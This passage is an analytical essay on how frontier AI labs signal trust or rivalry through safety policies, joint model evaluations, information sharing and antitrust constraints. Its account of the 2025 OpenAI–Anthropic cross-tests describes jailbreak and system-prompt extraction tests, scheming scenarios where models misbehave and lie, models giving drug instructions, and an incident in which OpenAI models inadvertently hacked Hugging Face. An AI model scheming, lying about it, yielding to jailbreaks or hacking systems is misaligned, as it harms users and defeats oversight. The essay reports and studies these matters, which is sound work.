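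METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve developers with such policies, and ten of them had made the promise in Seoul. Those ten include Naver in South Korea and G42 in the United Arab Emirates, which probably lose few researchers to Anthropic. For companies like these, the summits explain the policies better than the job market does.

Anthropic's example could still have mattered by influencing legislators, who then required its rivals to act. Anthropic says the principles behind its policy and others like it helped to inform laws in California and New York and the EU's code. OpenAI (2026) presented its May framework as explaining how its practices fit the Californian and European rules, and complying with a law reveals little about a company's attitude to competitors.

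Rivals may also have had a commercial reason to copy Anthropic. Kahn, in *Anthropic is all in on 'AI safety'*, reports that the company's focus on safety was helping it win large business clients. Dubach, in *Two Anthropics*, suggests that companies may have developed some of the similarities between their policies independently, under the same regulatory pressure. He calls the race-to-the-top claim "harder to falsify than it looks".

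The influence of recruits should be easiest to see in practices that matter mainly to staff. In May 2024 Vox reported that OpenAI had made departing employees promise never to criticise the company or risk losing their shares. OpenAI dropped the terms within days. In July an Anthropic co-founder acknowledged that some of Anthropic's severance agreements had contained non-disparagement clauses, and the company now promises not to use such clauses to stop people raising safety concerns. Press coverage started this change, and Anthropic was not the first to make it.

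### Promises that depend on rivals

Companies that watch one another can copy exceptions as well as safeguards. In a footnote to its October 2024 policy, Anthropic wrote that it might lower its safeguards if another developer passed a danger threshold without equivalent protections. Six months later, OpenAI reserved a similar right in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025). It said it would first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment and check that the adjustment did not meaningfully increase the overall risk. Fortune (2025) reported that critics objected to the clause.

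Google DeepMind's 2026 framework also takes rivals into account. When deciding whether a model's risk is acceptable, the company may consider whether equally capable models with few safeguards are already public, since one more release would then add little danger.

Anthropic went further in February 2026 and rewrote its whole policy around the problem. The new policy separates the measures Anthropic plans to take whatever others do from its recommendations for the industry, which it said it could not commit to following alone. It argued that if a careful lab paused while others continued, the least careful would set the pace. PC Gamer reported that Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, said unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows* (2026) presented the change as part of a wider loosening.

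The July version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) contains three promises that depend on competitors. Two of them concern "highly capable" models, roughly those that could take over AI research or dramatically speed it up.

| What Anthropic must have evidence of | What it promises |
|---|---|
| It has such a model, or soon will, and no competitor is close | To delay as needed until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, for as long as it believes it has a significant lead |
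| Every competitor that has such a model, or soon will, can make that argument | To match or exceed their safety, delaying if necessary |
| A competitor has a significantly better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | To make a significant effort to match it, though not necessarily to delay |

The third promise commits Anthropic to joining the race to the top as an imitator. The second is in effect an offer to rivals, because Anthropic would have to be cautious if they were. However, one careless competitor releases Anthropic from it. If each of four competitors has an independent 80% chance of meeting the standard, all four will meet it only about 41% of the time. Anthropic also judges the evidence itself, so a hostile lab could make the same offer at little risk. Anthropic adds that it would strongly consider pausing in other situations too.

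GovAI worried that other companies would use Anthropic's February rewrite as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reported that many close observers thought Anthropic had broken its promises, and asked why anyone else should make commitments that Anthropic could not. The next major revision, Google DeepMind's in April, was stricter in some respects. It raised the company's security standard for misuse risks and began tracking some dangers earlier, according to *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*.

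### The chatbot Anthropic held back

Anthropic's costliest potential signal of restraint came before any of these policies. It had an early version of Claude by the summer of 2022 but did not release the chatbot until March 2023, more than three months after OpenAI launched ChatGPT. CSET's 2023 report treated the delay as a costly signal. In a passage quoted in The Decoder's *Sam Altman's short-lived ouster from OpenAI was boardroom power struggle*, CSET argued that Anthropic had shown its willingness to avoid the "frantic corner-cutting" that ChatGPT seemed to provoke. CSET classed the revenue Anthropic might lose as an installment cost, and thought the company aimed to encourage responsible norms rather than win a larger market share later.

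This reading caused trouble inside OpenAI because Helen Toner, who co-wrote the report, sat on its board. Altman told her in an email that the paper put OpenAI at risk while the Federal Trade Commission was investigating the company, according to Futurism, which cites the New York Times. He reportedly objected to the damage that criticism from a director could do, not to CSET's reading of Anthropic's motives. Toner later said that Altman had lied to other directors to try to push her off the board (Fortune, 2024). According to The Decoder, he called his approach "ham-fisted" but denied that it was manipulative. His email suggests he feared that praise for a competitor's restraint could hurt OpenAI with a regulator, even though Anthropic had not aimed its decision at regulators.

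Amodei's account broadly supports CSET's. In Time's *Inside Anthropic*, he compared the decision to the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players who each pursue their own advantage end up worse off than if they had cooperated. Tech Newsday's *Amodei says Anthropic had Claude before ChatGPT* (2026) reported that in February 2026 he said he had feared starting an arms race and having too little time to build safely, and called the decision "very commercially expensive".

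But Anthropic had other reasons for waiting. In March 2023 it wrote that it had chosen to use the model for safety research before offering it to the public. Amodei also told Kahn that when Anthropic started, "We didn't have any idea about how we would make money." Without a business plan, Anthropic may not have seen holding back a chatbot as a large sacrifice.

The strength of a costly signal depends on what the sender expected to lose, and few people foresaw how popular ChatGPT would be. Suppose Anthropic saw a 10% chance that releasing Claude early would be worth $10 billion and a 90% chance that it would be worth nothing. Its expected loss from waiting would then have been $1 billion, which is a tenth of what the loss would appear to be in hindsight but still a large sum for a young company.

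Hardly anyone outside Anthropic could have observed the delay at the time. Employees knew about it, and some investors and outside testers probably did too. Competitors could tell from Anthropic's research papers that it was training chatbots, but they couldn't easily tell whether it was holding a product back or had nothing ready to sell.

Suppose a rival thought there was a 20% chance that Anthropic had a chatbot ready to release, and that Anthropic would certainly release it if its enmity was high and certainly wait if its enmity was low. The probability of seeing no release would then be 100% if Anthropic had low enmity and 80% if it had high enmity. That is a likelihood ratio of 1.25, so a rival that started at even odds would raise its belief in low enmity to about 0.56. If the rival had known the chatbot was ready, seeing no release would have made it certain that Anthropic had low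 enmity.

OpenAI does not seem to have felt reassured. The New York Times reported in February 2023 that OpenAI executives had rushed ChatGPT out partly because they feared a competitor would release a chatbot first. Anthropic explained its delay a month later, when it was about to launch Claude and needed customers, so they were an obvious audience for the explanation.

The decision did not have that audience in 2022. Regulators and the public did not know about the delay, so Anthropic could not have expected much immediate credit from them. That makes the delay better evidence of Anthropic's aims than a public promise would have been, although a fear of racing would explain it as well as little hostility towards OpenAI would.

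## OpenAI and Anthropic test each other's models

OpenAI could see very little of Anthropic's restraint in 2022, but in the summer of 2025 each company ran its own safety tests on models the other had already released. Both published their results on 27 August. OpenAI (2025) called the exercise a "first-of-its-kind joint evaluation". That same summer, Anthropic cut off OpenAI's commercial access to its Claude models.

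### The tests and their results

OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini, which powered ChatGPT at the time. The testing took place in June and July, according to heise online's *Jailbreak or drug lab?*

OpenAI accessed the Claude models through Anthropic's public API, which paying developers use to send requests to a model. Both companies relaxed some of the safeguards outside the model because these would have interrupted the tests. For instance, a filter that blocks dangerous requests would prevent a tester from seeing how the model itself responds to them.

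OpenAI's main tests covered four kinds of behaviour:

| Behaviour | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Keeping a secret | Users try to extract a password from the model's instructions | Opus 4, Sonnet 4 and o3 all had perfect scores |
| Resisting "jailbreaks", or tricks to get forbidden answers | 60 forbidden questions, each disguised in about 20 ways | Both Claude models, o3 and o4-mini mostly resisted; GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were easier to fool |
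| Getting facts right | Questions about people and general knowledge, without web access | The Claude models declined up to 70% of the time; o3 and o4-mini answered more often and made more errors |
| Scheming | 13 scenarios, each run 100 times, that tempt a model to misbehave and lie about it | o3 and Sonnet 4 did best overall; there was almost no difference between the companies |

Comparisons between the companies' models are rough. OpenAI had developed almost all the scheming scenarios by looking for weaknesses in its own smaller models, which may have made the scenarios easier for Claude. The Claude models also looked more accurate than they were because they often refused to answer. On one set of general knowledge questions, their ratio of right to wrong answers was about the same as o3's.

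Anthropic used simulated conversations to look for sabotage, self-preservation, willingness to help with misuse, and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). It found no serious misalignment in any of the models, according to Techzine's *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests* (2025). GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini were more willing than the others to help with misuse, and sometimes gave detailed instructions for making drugs. But o3 did best, and VentureBeat's *OpenAI Anthropic cross tests expose jailbreak and misuse risks* reported that Anthropic found it better aligned than Claude Opus 4. Both companies have since replaced all these models.

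### What the rival received

Each company gave its rival access to its models with fewer safeguards and a chance to publish embarrassing results about them. The public saw two coordinated posts, and Engadget's *OpenAI and Anthropic conducted safety evaluations of each other's AI systems* called the exercise "a rare moment of collaboration between rivals".

Each company gave up little by granting access, because both already sold these models to the public. A lab can also study its rivals' models without their help. In the summer of 2026, Anthropic (2026) ran simulations on models from five other developers, including OpenAI, apparently not as part of a joint exercise.

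Letting a rival publish one's flaws is less convincing as a costly signal of goodwill when the exchange is mutual, because the rival's flaws come out too, and a hostile lab welcomes that more than a friendly one does. Suppose each lab loses 4 when its own flaws become public and gains 4 from improvements that the other's findings make possible. Suppose each lab also values its rival's losses, and minds its rival's gains, in proportion to its hostility.

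| Effect of the exchange | Lab with enmity 0.25 | Lab with enmity 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Its own flaws become public | −4 | −4 |
| Its rival's flaws become public | +1 | +4 |
| Its own models improve | +4 | +4 |
| Its rival's models improve | −1 | −4 |
| Total | 0 | 0 |

Both labs break even, so taking part is not evidence of how much enmity a lab feels. If the improvements were worth 6 to each lab instead of 4, the friendlier lab would gain 1.5 from the exchange and the hostile one would still break even. If they were worth only 2, the friendlier lab would lose 1.5. The exchange is therefore a sign of low enmity only if the findings were more useful than embarrassing.

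Anthropic's results do not seem to have been very useful to OpenAI. OpenAI wrote that the weaknesses Anthropic found "generally align with our own active research priorities", and it valued Anthropic's more unusual scenarios, such as those about whistleblowing, mainly as further confirmation that its models behaved well. It named no change it had made because of them. GPT-5, which had come out on 7 August, was better at resisting misuse, and OpenAI said this was partly due to a training technique of its own.

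The embarrassment was also limited because the criticism applied to older models. By the time the reports appeared, OpenAI had launched GPT-5 and Anthropic had launched Claude Opus 4.1. OpenAI's post mentioned GPT-5's improvements in its first paragraph.

### The dispute over access to Claude

On 1 August 2025, less than four weeks before the two reports came out, Wired reported that Anthropic had cut off OpenAI's access to Claude. Anthropic's terms forbid customers from using its models to develop competing products. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic blocks OpenAI from accessing Claude models over alleged contract breach*, Anthropic said that OpenAI's technical staff had been using Anthropic's programming tool, Claude Code, ahead of the launch of GPT-5.

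According to TechRepublic's *Claude API Controversy*, OpenAI replied that it was "industry standard" to evaluate other companies' systems to measure progress and improve safety, and that it had not used Claude to work on its own code. An OpenAI spokeswoman also told Wired that the decision was disappointing because Anthropic could still use OpenAI's API.

Anthropic said it would still allow OpenAI access for benchmarking and safety evaluations. That exception is hard to enforce, because a company can use the same answers to make its model safer or more competitive. OpenAI's comparisons reportedly covered coding and creative writing as well as Claude's handling of self-harm and defamation.

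The cutoff followed a similar decision earlier in 2025, when Anthropic restricted access for Windsurf, a coding start-up, after rumours that OpenAI would buy it. In both cases Anthropic gave up revenue to avoid helping OpenAI, which a lab that did not care who won would have had little reason to do. But a lab with moderate enmity might have done the same to protect its coding business, so these decisions are stronger evidence against very low enmity than for extreme hostility.

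An observer can combine the two acts by multiplying their likelihood ratios, assuming that, for a lab of either type, one decision did not affect the other. Suppose a low-enmity lab would have joined the safety exchange with a probability of 60% and a high-enmity lab with a probability of 40%, a ratio of 1.5. Suppose also that a low-enmity lab would have cut off a rival's commercial access with a probability of 40% and a high-enmity lab with a probability of 80%, a ratio of 0.5. The product is 0.75, so an observer who began at even odds should end up about 43% confident that Anthropic had low enmity. An observer who saw only the safety exchange would have ended up at 60%.

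This calculation applies only to Anthropic. OpenAI joined the same exchange and left its own API open to Anthropic, but it earned money from that access, and saying publicly that its API was open made Anthropic look like the less cooperative company.

A shared interest in safety explains this combination of acts well. An accident involving ChatGPT could hurt Anthropic too, so Anthropic benefits if OpenAI's models are safe, but it does not benefit in the same way if they get better at writing software. A lab can therefore want its rival's products to be safe and still want customers to choose its own.

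The exchange and the cutoff may also reflect the attitudes of different people. TechCrunch reported that the cutoff affected a different team at OpenAI from the one doing the safety tests. Nicholas Carlini, a safety researcher at Anthropic, told TechCrunch he wanted OpenAI's safety researchers to keep their access. Researchers who have worked together may feel little hostility even while their employers compete for customers. If so, the exchange would be better evidence of the researchers' attitudes than of those of the executives who would decide whether to slow down in a race.

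### Reading the exchange as a signal between rivals

Some of what the companies did for each other had little publicity value. OpenAI checked the automatic grader it had used on the jailbreak test and found many errors, more often for the two Claude models. It concluded that these errors caused most of the apparent gap between the Claude models and its own reasoning models. In another test, OpenAI's models did better when they received instructions through a channel that Claude lacks, so OpenAI left those scores out of the main comparison. Few readers would have noticed if OpenAI had let its own models look better. Anthropic published a result in which a competitor's model beat its own.

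However, each company knew that the other was about to publish a report on its models. Even a hostile lab would have had reason to be fair if it feared an unfair report in return.

Both companies also published their reports despite the dispute over Claude, and both said the dispute was unrelated to the tests, according to Briefly's *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests*. Either could have withheld its report after the cutoff, but by then the testing was largely finished, and withdrawing would have drawn attention to the quarrel.

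Testing a rival's model can also reassure a lab in a way that an announcement cannot. Anthropic designed its own scenarios and watched how o3 responded, so it did not have to take OpenAI's word that the model was hard to misuse. Like an outside audit, such testing could reassure a lab even if its rival were hostile. But the tests measured how finished models behaved, so they could not show how carefully OpenAI would train or release the next one.

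The best evidence for this reading came in September 2026, when The Information's *OpenAI and Anthropic Neared Deal to Stress-Test Each Other’s AI* reported that the companies had almost agreed to test each other's models again. Wallstreetcn's *报道：OpenAI和Anthropic正在洽谈相互进行压力测试*, a Chinese summary of that report, says the companies and their lawyers had discussed a legally binding agreement earlier in the year. Each would have had API access to the other's commercial models, but not to unreleased ones, and each promised not to keep the other's data.

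Outsiders learned of these talks from the press, so the companies could not have earned much public credit while negotiating, though they may have planned to announce the result. The promise about data would also have mattered much more to a competitor than to the public. A company can train a cheaper model on a stronger model's answers, a practice called distillation, and deleting the answers after a test would make that harder. The promise suggests that the companies took the work seriously but did not trust each other.

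### Reading it as a display for outsiders

OpenAI listed among the exercise's goals to "demonstrate how labs can collaborate on issues of safety and alignment", which requires an audience. If the two labs had wanted only each other's findings, they could have exchanged them privately. Instead they published on the same day, and OpenAI's post praised the exercise as a path for the whole industry. Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI, Anthropic Team Up For Research On Hallucinations, Jailbreaking* said the collaboration was notable because the companies were rivals. The more hostile they seemed, then, the better the publicity was likely to be.

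Several outside audiences had reason to care about the exercise. California's legislature was about to vote on SB 53, and a joint exercise suggested that labs could hold one another to account. VentureBeat used the results to advise business customers on testing GPT-5. By September 2026 both companies were preparing to sell shares to the public. Axios' *AI+* (2026) described them as trying to convince Wall Street that they were growing fast while assuring governments that their models were safe. That pressure was weaker in 2025, but both companies already depended on investors and officials.

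The terms of the exchange also support this reading. The companies tested only public models, which kept their most valuable secrets out of the exercise, and the posts gave them a visible result. As with the 2026 accord, a small outside reward would have been enough to persuade a hostile lab to take part.

Anthropic argued that tests like these improve when organisations compare notes, because no single team can explore every useful scenario. Publishing the results let researchers outside the two companies compare notes too. It also made it harder for either company to ignore what the other had found.

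The timing and tone of the posts fit a display for the public, but OpenAI's care in correcting Claude's scores is easier to explain if it also expected Anthropic to read its post closely. Both companies were probably addressing each other as well as the public. But a shared interest in safer models could explain what they wrote to each other, so the exchange is at most weak evidence of little enmity between them.

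### Whether the companies did it again

Neither company had announced a second joint exercise by early December 2026. Ehsan (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Almost Agreed to Test Each Other's AI*, relays a report that the 2026 deal reached the contract stage before the companies abandoned it "for unknown reasons". Ehsan suggests that one obstacle was that testers could use their access for distillation. Another was that a rival's written warning would document that the developer knew of a risk, which could hurt it in court if it released the model anyway.

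Both obstacles could stop a friendly lab as well as a hostile one, so the collapse is weak evidence of enmity. The liability problem may get worse as the tests improve, because a more serious warning would be more damaging in a lawsuit. Meanwhile, the companies remained rivals, and Daily Sabah's *Anthropic vs. OpenAI* describes them racing to be first to list their shares. Anthropic announced a confidential filing on 1 June 2026, and OpenAI followed a week later.

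Further evidence could help to separate the two readings of the 2025 exchange:

| Observation | Reading it would favour | What is known |
|---|---|---|
| The companies repeat the tests after the novelty has worn off | Signal between rivals | They came close in 2026 |
| They exchange test results without publishing them | Signal between rivals | No such exchange has come to light, but outsiders might not hear of one |
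| One company changes a model because of the other's findings | Signal between rivals | OpenAI's post named no such change |
| They test each other's models before release | Signal between rivals | The 2025 exercise and the 2026 draft both left out unreleased models |
| They cooperate only when a law or share sale is near | Display for outsiders | The 2025 posts came weeks before California passed SB 53, but the 2026 talks were private |

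Any of the first four observations would show that the companies valued what they learned from each other, but a shared interest could explain that. As with the 2023 promise to share information, a better test of enmity is whether a company shares a useful finding when keeping it secret would give it an advantage. For example, a lab might find a cheap way to fix a weakness that was driving away a rival's customers. This choice is most likely to arise with security findings, and the companies already exchange some information about threats, within the limits of antitrust law.

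## Sharing security findings under antitrust law

A lab that finds a security weakness often has to keep it quiet, because anyone who reads an announcement could exploit it. But if thousands of organisations have to fix the weakness, somebody eventually has to tell them all. Whether a lab shares a finding privately or publicly therefore depends mostly on who needs it and who could misuse it, so the choice is a poor guide to what one lab thinks of another. Antitrust law also skews the choice, because a private agreement between competitors is legally much riskier than a company's public statement about its own plans.

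### The Frontier Model Forum

The main private channel between the labs is the Frontier Model Forum, a non-profit that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in July 2023. Amazon and Meta joined in 2024. The Forum supports independent research through an AI Safety Fund. In March 2025, it announced that its members had agreed to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities in advanced AI. The sharing is voluntary, and Felstead (2025) notes in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* that very few details of how it works are public.

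One known use of this sharing is to detect distillation, or training a model on a competitor's answers. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. Bloomberg reported in April that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were sharing information through the Forum to detect such attempts. Warnings help competitors because a copier blocked by one lab can move on to another.

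Cooperation of this kind can grow while enmity among the partners stays the same. Suppose that exchanging warnings costs a lab 2 in staff time and lost secrecy. The exchange saves the lab an amount t, saves its partner the same amount, and deprives the copier of the same amount again. The lab minds its partner's gain in proportion to its enmity towards the partner, e, and values the copier's loss in full. The exchange is then worth

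t − et + t − 2 = t(2 − e) − 2.

A lab with an enmity of 0.25 will share once t passes about 1.14, and a lab with an enmity of 1 will share once t passes 2. If copying gets worse and t rises from 1 to 4, both labs switch from refusing to sharing, even though their enmity hasn't changed. Sharing distinguishes the friendlier lab from the more hostile one only when the threat is modest, with t between about 1.14 and 2.

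The threat was probably more than modest by the time of the Forum's agreement. Two months earlier, DeepSeek had released R1, a model that came close to the best American ones, and OpenAI had said it had evidence that DeepSeek was copying its models. But the agreement covers much besides copying, and nothing public shows that DeepSeek prompted it. The exchanges are private, so members earn little public credit for any particular warning they pass on, and publicity is an unlikely motive for the exchanges themselves. However, a common opponent explains them just as well as goodwill does.

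### A public letter about cyber defence

On 27 August 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon's cloud division and more than 100 other organisations published an open letter warning of AI-enabled cyberattacks. The signatories included telecoms, banks, think tanks and companies that sell security products. Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* reported that the signatories thought organisations had only months to prepare.

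The letter urged every organisation to fix its worst weaknesses and demand better security from its suppliers. It asked security and technology companies to share threat intelligence, and governments to coordinate and fund defence. It also asked frontier developers to give defenders access to their most capable models during major incidents, along with money and training. But Axios noted that the signatories set no deadlines and promised no specific investments.

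The letter is almost useless as evidence about whether the labs are hostile to each other. Signing it required no sacrifice or binding commitment, and none of its requests would have made one lab give up an advantage over another. It was meant for hospitals, water companies and governments, which the labs could not have reached by talking privately among themselves. The letter had to be public to serve its stated purpose, so its publicity is no reason to doubt that the signatories meant what they wrote.

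The labs also had their reputations to consider. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *OpenAI, Anthropic, others urge cyber defense action as AI models improve* reports that OpenAI's models inadvertently hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in July, and that OpenAI admitted the day before the letter appeared that it could have reacted sooner. A letter about attackers using AI may have drawn some attention away from accidents at the labs. The timing is only weak evidence for this, since collecting more than 100 signatures takes a while.

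The warning also did not conflict with the labs' commercial plans. Five days later, OpenAI said its Astra model had reached a "critical" level of cyber capability and that it would at first offer the strongest of these capabilities only to trusted testers, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026). A lab that warns of attacks can both show governments that it takes the danger seriously and persuade customers that they need AI for defence.

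### The cryptography disclosures

The second public act of 2026 came on 5 December, after months of secrecy. Anthropic and OpenAI announced that, while testing unreleased models, their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public. The weaknesses did not affect the newer "post-quantum" standards, which the US government had adopted to withstand future quantum computers.

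The US government was the first outside audience. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that the labs had been discussing their progress with the administration since the summer. They spoke to the National Security Agency (NSA), which makes and breaks codes for the government, and to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which tests AI models.

| When, in 2026 | What happened | Who learned of it |
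|---|---|---|
| From the summer | Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google reported unexpectedly fast progress on the relevant mathematics | US officials |
| October and November | Anthropic and then Google reportedly stopped such research | US officials |
| 2 December | Three US agencies announced that AI companies had disclosed discoveries, without naming the companies | The public |
| 5 December | Anthropic and OpenAI said that they had made the discoveries | The public |

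In their joint statement of 2 December, the NSA and two other agencies wrote that the discoveries affected "some cryptography currently in use". *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reported that the NSA separately told the operators of the most sensitive government networks to "immediately accelerate" their move to post-quantum methods. The same day, Amazon, Anthropic, Apple, Cloudflare, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Oracle endorsed the government's advice in two sentences (Anthropic, *Joint statement on transition to post-quantum cryptography*, 2026). Several of these companies compete fiercely, but they gave up almost nothing by endorsing official security advice.

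In the statement of 5 December, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI named no algorithms and withheld their methods and the exact dates of their discoveries. They said they had restricted access to the findings and tightened security around their most capable models. Both were strengthening safeguards so that their models would not help anyone develop new attacks on widely used cryptography. Both had planned to move their own systems to post-quantum methods over several years, but now aimed to finish in the first half of 2027.

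News organisations had already reported a pause in research, though the two companies did not announce one. The New York Times reported on 3 December that the NSA had asked both to stop their cryptography research and to confine any future work to a small team coordinating with the agency (Faisal, 2026, *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports*). Reuters then reported that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had all paused such work. It also reported that the NSA was considering rules that could require researchers to hold security clearances and give the agency a first look at findings (Constantin, 2026, *NSA AI cryptography curbs*). On 8 December, *NSA says it isn't slowing AI* (Barrett, 2026) reported that the agency was disputing accounts of a requested pause. VandeHei, whose sources said the administration had made the request, thought it unclear whether every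 lab had complied.

### Reading the December statement

The statement was meant for the government as well as the public. Anthropic and OpenAI cited the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's argument that slowing legitimate research will not stop adversaries from making the same discoveries, and they noted that other countries have labs too. Both companies had reportedly just received a request to stop, and they were publicly arguing against stopping for long. They also consulted officials closely about what to disclose, and the White House promoted the result on social media.

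Rivalry between the companies affected the presentation only slightly. Anthropic and OpenAI each put their own name first in their version of the title, but both withheld the dates, which gave up the chance to claim to have been first. A company trying to impress customers at its rival's expense would have wanted to make that claim if it could. However, precise dates would also have helped outsiders estimate how fast the unreleased models were improving, so the companies may have withheld them as part of the security plan.

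In July, Anthropic acted alone in publishing *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026), which details two cryptographic results found with Claude Mythos Preview. Neither affected any system in use. When later findings did affect deployed cryptography, Anthropic told the government privately and withheld the details. The danger of the later findings explains why Anthropic handled them differently, and its attitude toward OpenAI need not have changed.

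The reported pause was a bigger sacrifice for the labs than the statement was. A lab that stops promising research while its competitors continue may fall behind, and the public could not reward a sacrifice that it didn't know about. According to Reuters' sources, as relayed in *NSA Weighs Security Clearances for AI Code-Breaking* (Faisal, 2026), Anthropic had been holding back since October, while Google nearly stopped its work only in November. On the face of it, weeks of unannounced restraint by one lab while another continued would be good evidence of low enmity.

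The NSA's role greatly weakens that evidence. VandeHei reports that the administration has rejected or pulled back several unreleased models, so each lab had a strong reason to comply with the agency's wishes. A lab hostile to its rivals would have been almost as likely to comply as a friendly one, so the likelihood ratio is close to 1. The different starting dates also suggest that the labs responded to the government separately and had not agreed to stop together.

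### Which agreements the law puts at risk

If the labs had arranged such a pause among themselves, they might have broken the law. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust statute, prohibits any "contract, combination" or "conspiracy" that restrains trade. Courts judge most agreements between competitors under the "rule of reason", which means weighing the benefits to competition against the harm. They treat a few kinds of agreement as illegal "per se", without considering the reasons for them. Felstead, an AI policy fellow at the Center for Law & AI Risk, applies these rules to the labs:

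| Type of agreement | What it might look like between labs | Legal risk |
|---|---|---|
| Limiting output | Promising each other to pause development or delay models | High, and possibly illegal per se |
| Fixing prices | Setting a minimum price for safer models to pay for safety research | Illegal per se |
| Dividing markets | One lab serving businesses while the other serves consumers | Illegal per se |
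| Exchanging commercial secrets | Revealing prices or release dates along with safety findings | Serious, because it can help companies collude |
| Exchanging safety findings | Testing each other's models or reporting accidents | Probably low |

Felstead concluded in 2025 that most safety cooperation, such as OpenAI and Anthropic's tests of each other's models, would probably survive an antitrust challenge, but that uncertainty could still deter it. State attorneys general and private parties can sue as well as the enforcement agencies, and a private party that wins can collect three times its losses.

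Triple damages can stop a project that is very likely to be legal. Suppose a lab expects to gain $100 million from sharing safety research with a competitor. Its lawyers see a 5% chance that a court will rule the arrangement illegal and find that it caused $1 billion of harm. With triple damages, the expected cost is 5% of $3 billion, or $150 million, so the lab declines. With ordinary damages, the expected cost would be $50 million and the lab would go ahead, so a competitor would be wrong to take the refusal as a sign of hostility.

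An agreed pause is riskier. *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026), a Lawfare article published in June, compares several versions of a scheme by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett in which developers stop work when a model shows dangerous capabilities. If each lab decides for itself, the legal risk is small because there is no agreement. A contract between labs to pause could be illegal per se. In an intermediate version, each lab signs a separate contract with the same auditor. This is easier to defend, but one lab's failed test would still force another to stop. If a statute required the pause, the antitrust problem would largely disappear. The NSA's reported request lies somewhere between the auditor version and a statutory pause, since a request from an agency is not a statute.

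Good intentions may not be a defence under antitrust law. The Supreme Court held in 1978 that a society of engineers could not justify a ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would make buildings unsafe. Felstead thinks a court might be more lenient about catastrophic risks that fall mostly on people outside the transaction, but doubts that a lab's lawyers would want to litigate the question for years.

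The law therefore discourages the commitments that would most reassure a rival. Felstead points out that a pause works only if labs bind themselves, notify one another, verify compliance and punish cheating, and that these features would prove in court that an agreement existed. A lab can safely give a competitor assurances that don't bind it, which CSET calls "cheap talk", but it takes a legal risk if it makes a binding commitment, which CSET calls "tying hands". If labs appear to give each other only vague assurances, their lawyers may have ruled out anything firmer.

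### The Banks–Schiff bill and OpenAI's answer

Congress has made exceptions before. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 allowed companies to exchange information about cyber threats without breaking antitrust law. The act lapsed for several weeks in the autumn of 2025 before Congress temporarily revived it. An older law, the National Cooperative Research and Production Act, guarantees that courts will judge joint research under the rule of reason, and it spares companies that notify the government from triple damages. It does not cover agreements to restrict output, so Felstead proposes amending it to allow pauses that are temporary, transparent and open to review.

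In July 2026 Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Adam Schiff, a Democrat, introduced the Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act. It would let AI companies share information about loss of control over AI systems, cyber and biological threats, and attempts by Chinese companies to extract data. In mid-September Claims Journal reported, citing one unnamed person, that the bill had become part of the annual defence bill. It also reported that the odds of any AI proposal passing before the end of the year were slim. As reported, the bill's antitrust exemption covers the exchange of information, so an agreement to slow down would probably still be legally risky.

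At the Washington briefing in September, Chris Lehane of OpenAI said that his company did not need an antitrust waiver to work with Anthropic and Google on safety. He argued that companies in other industries, such as airlines, had long helped one another with safety. There is also a precedent in computer security. In 2014 the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforce the antitrust laws, said that properly designed sharing of cyber threat information was unlikely to raise concerns.

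Lehane is probably right if the labs only exchange safety findings. But Dario Amodei of Anthropic, who had asked the government to mediate such cooperation or at least issue waivers, was calling for the industry to slow down, which could involve limiting output. So the two men may have been describing different plans more than disagreeing about the law. Lehane also had a reason to sound confident regardless of what his lawyers thought. He had just said that the companies had been working together for several weeks, and saying they needed a waiver would have meant admitting that those talks were legally doubtful.

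A lab that asks for an antitrust exemption to share security findings may be misread as wanting to collude. *OpenAI, Anthropic, and Google Join Forces for Safety as Antitrust Concerns Mount* (Yildirim, 2026) reports that on the day of Lehane's briefing, the FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, said he was "deeply suspicious" of companies that wanted both regulation and an antitrust exemption. Aidan Gomez, the chief executive of Cohere, a smaller AI company, called the labs' plans "a cartel by another name". Gomez has an interest in the matter, because rules written by the largest labs could hurt Cohere. That isn't enough to dismiss his argument, since labs planning to collude would also ask for an exemption. But they would want a broad one. An exemption limited to warnings about bioweapons, hacking and loss of control would be much less useful for keeping prices up, so the scope of the exemption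 a lab requests is better evidence of its purpose than the request itself.

### Public offers and private deals

A lab that wants to offer restraint to its rivals may have to do so publicly, by announcing what it will do, or would do if they did the same, and letting them respond. Anthropic did this in June 2026, when it wrote that it expected to slow down or pause if other leading developers verifiably did so too. Only those developers could meet the condition, although governments and the public could also read the offer.

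Suppose an observer thinks such an offer is equally likely to be meant for rivals or for outsiders, and that a lab addressing outsiders will always speak publicly. If private talks were legally safe, a lab addressing rivals might speak publicly only 20% of the time, and a public offer would have about a 17% chance of being meant for rivals. If legal risk leads that lab to speak publicly 80% of the time, the chance rises to about 44%. The public setting is then only weak evidence that the offer is meant for outsiders.

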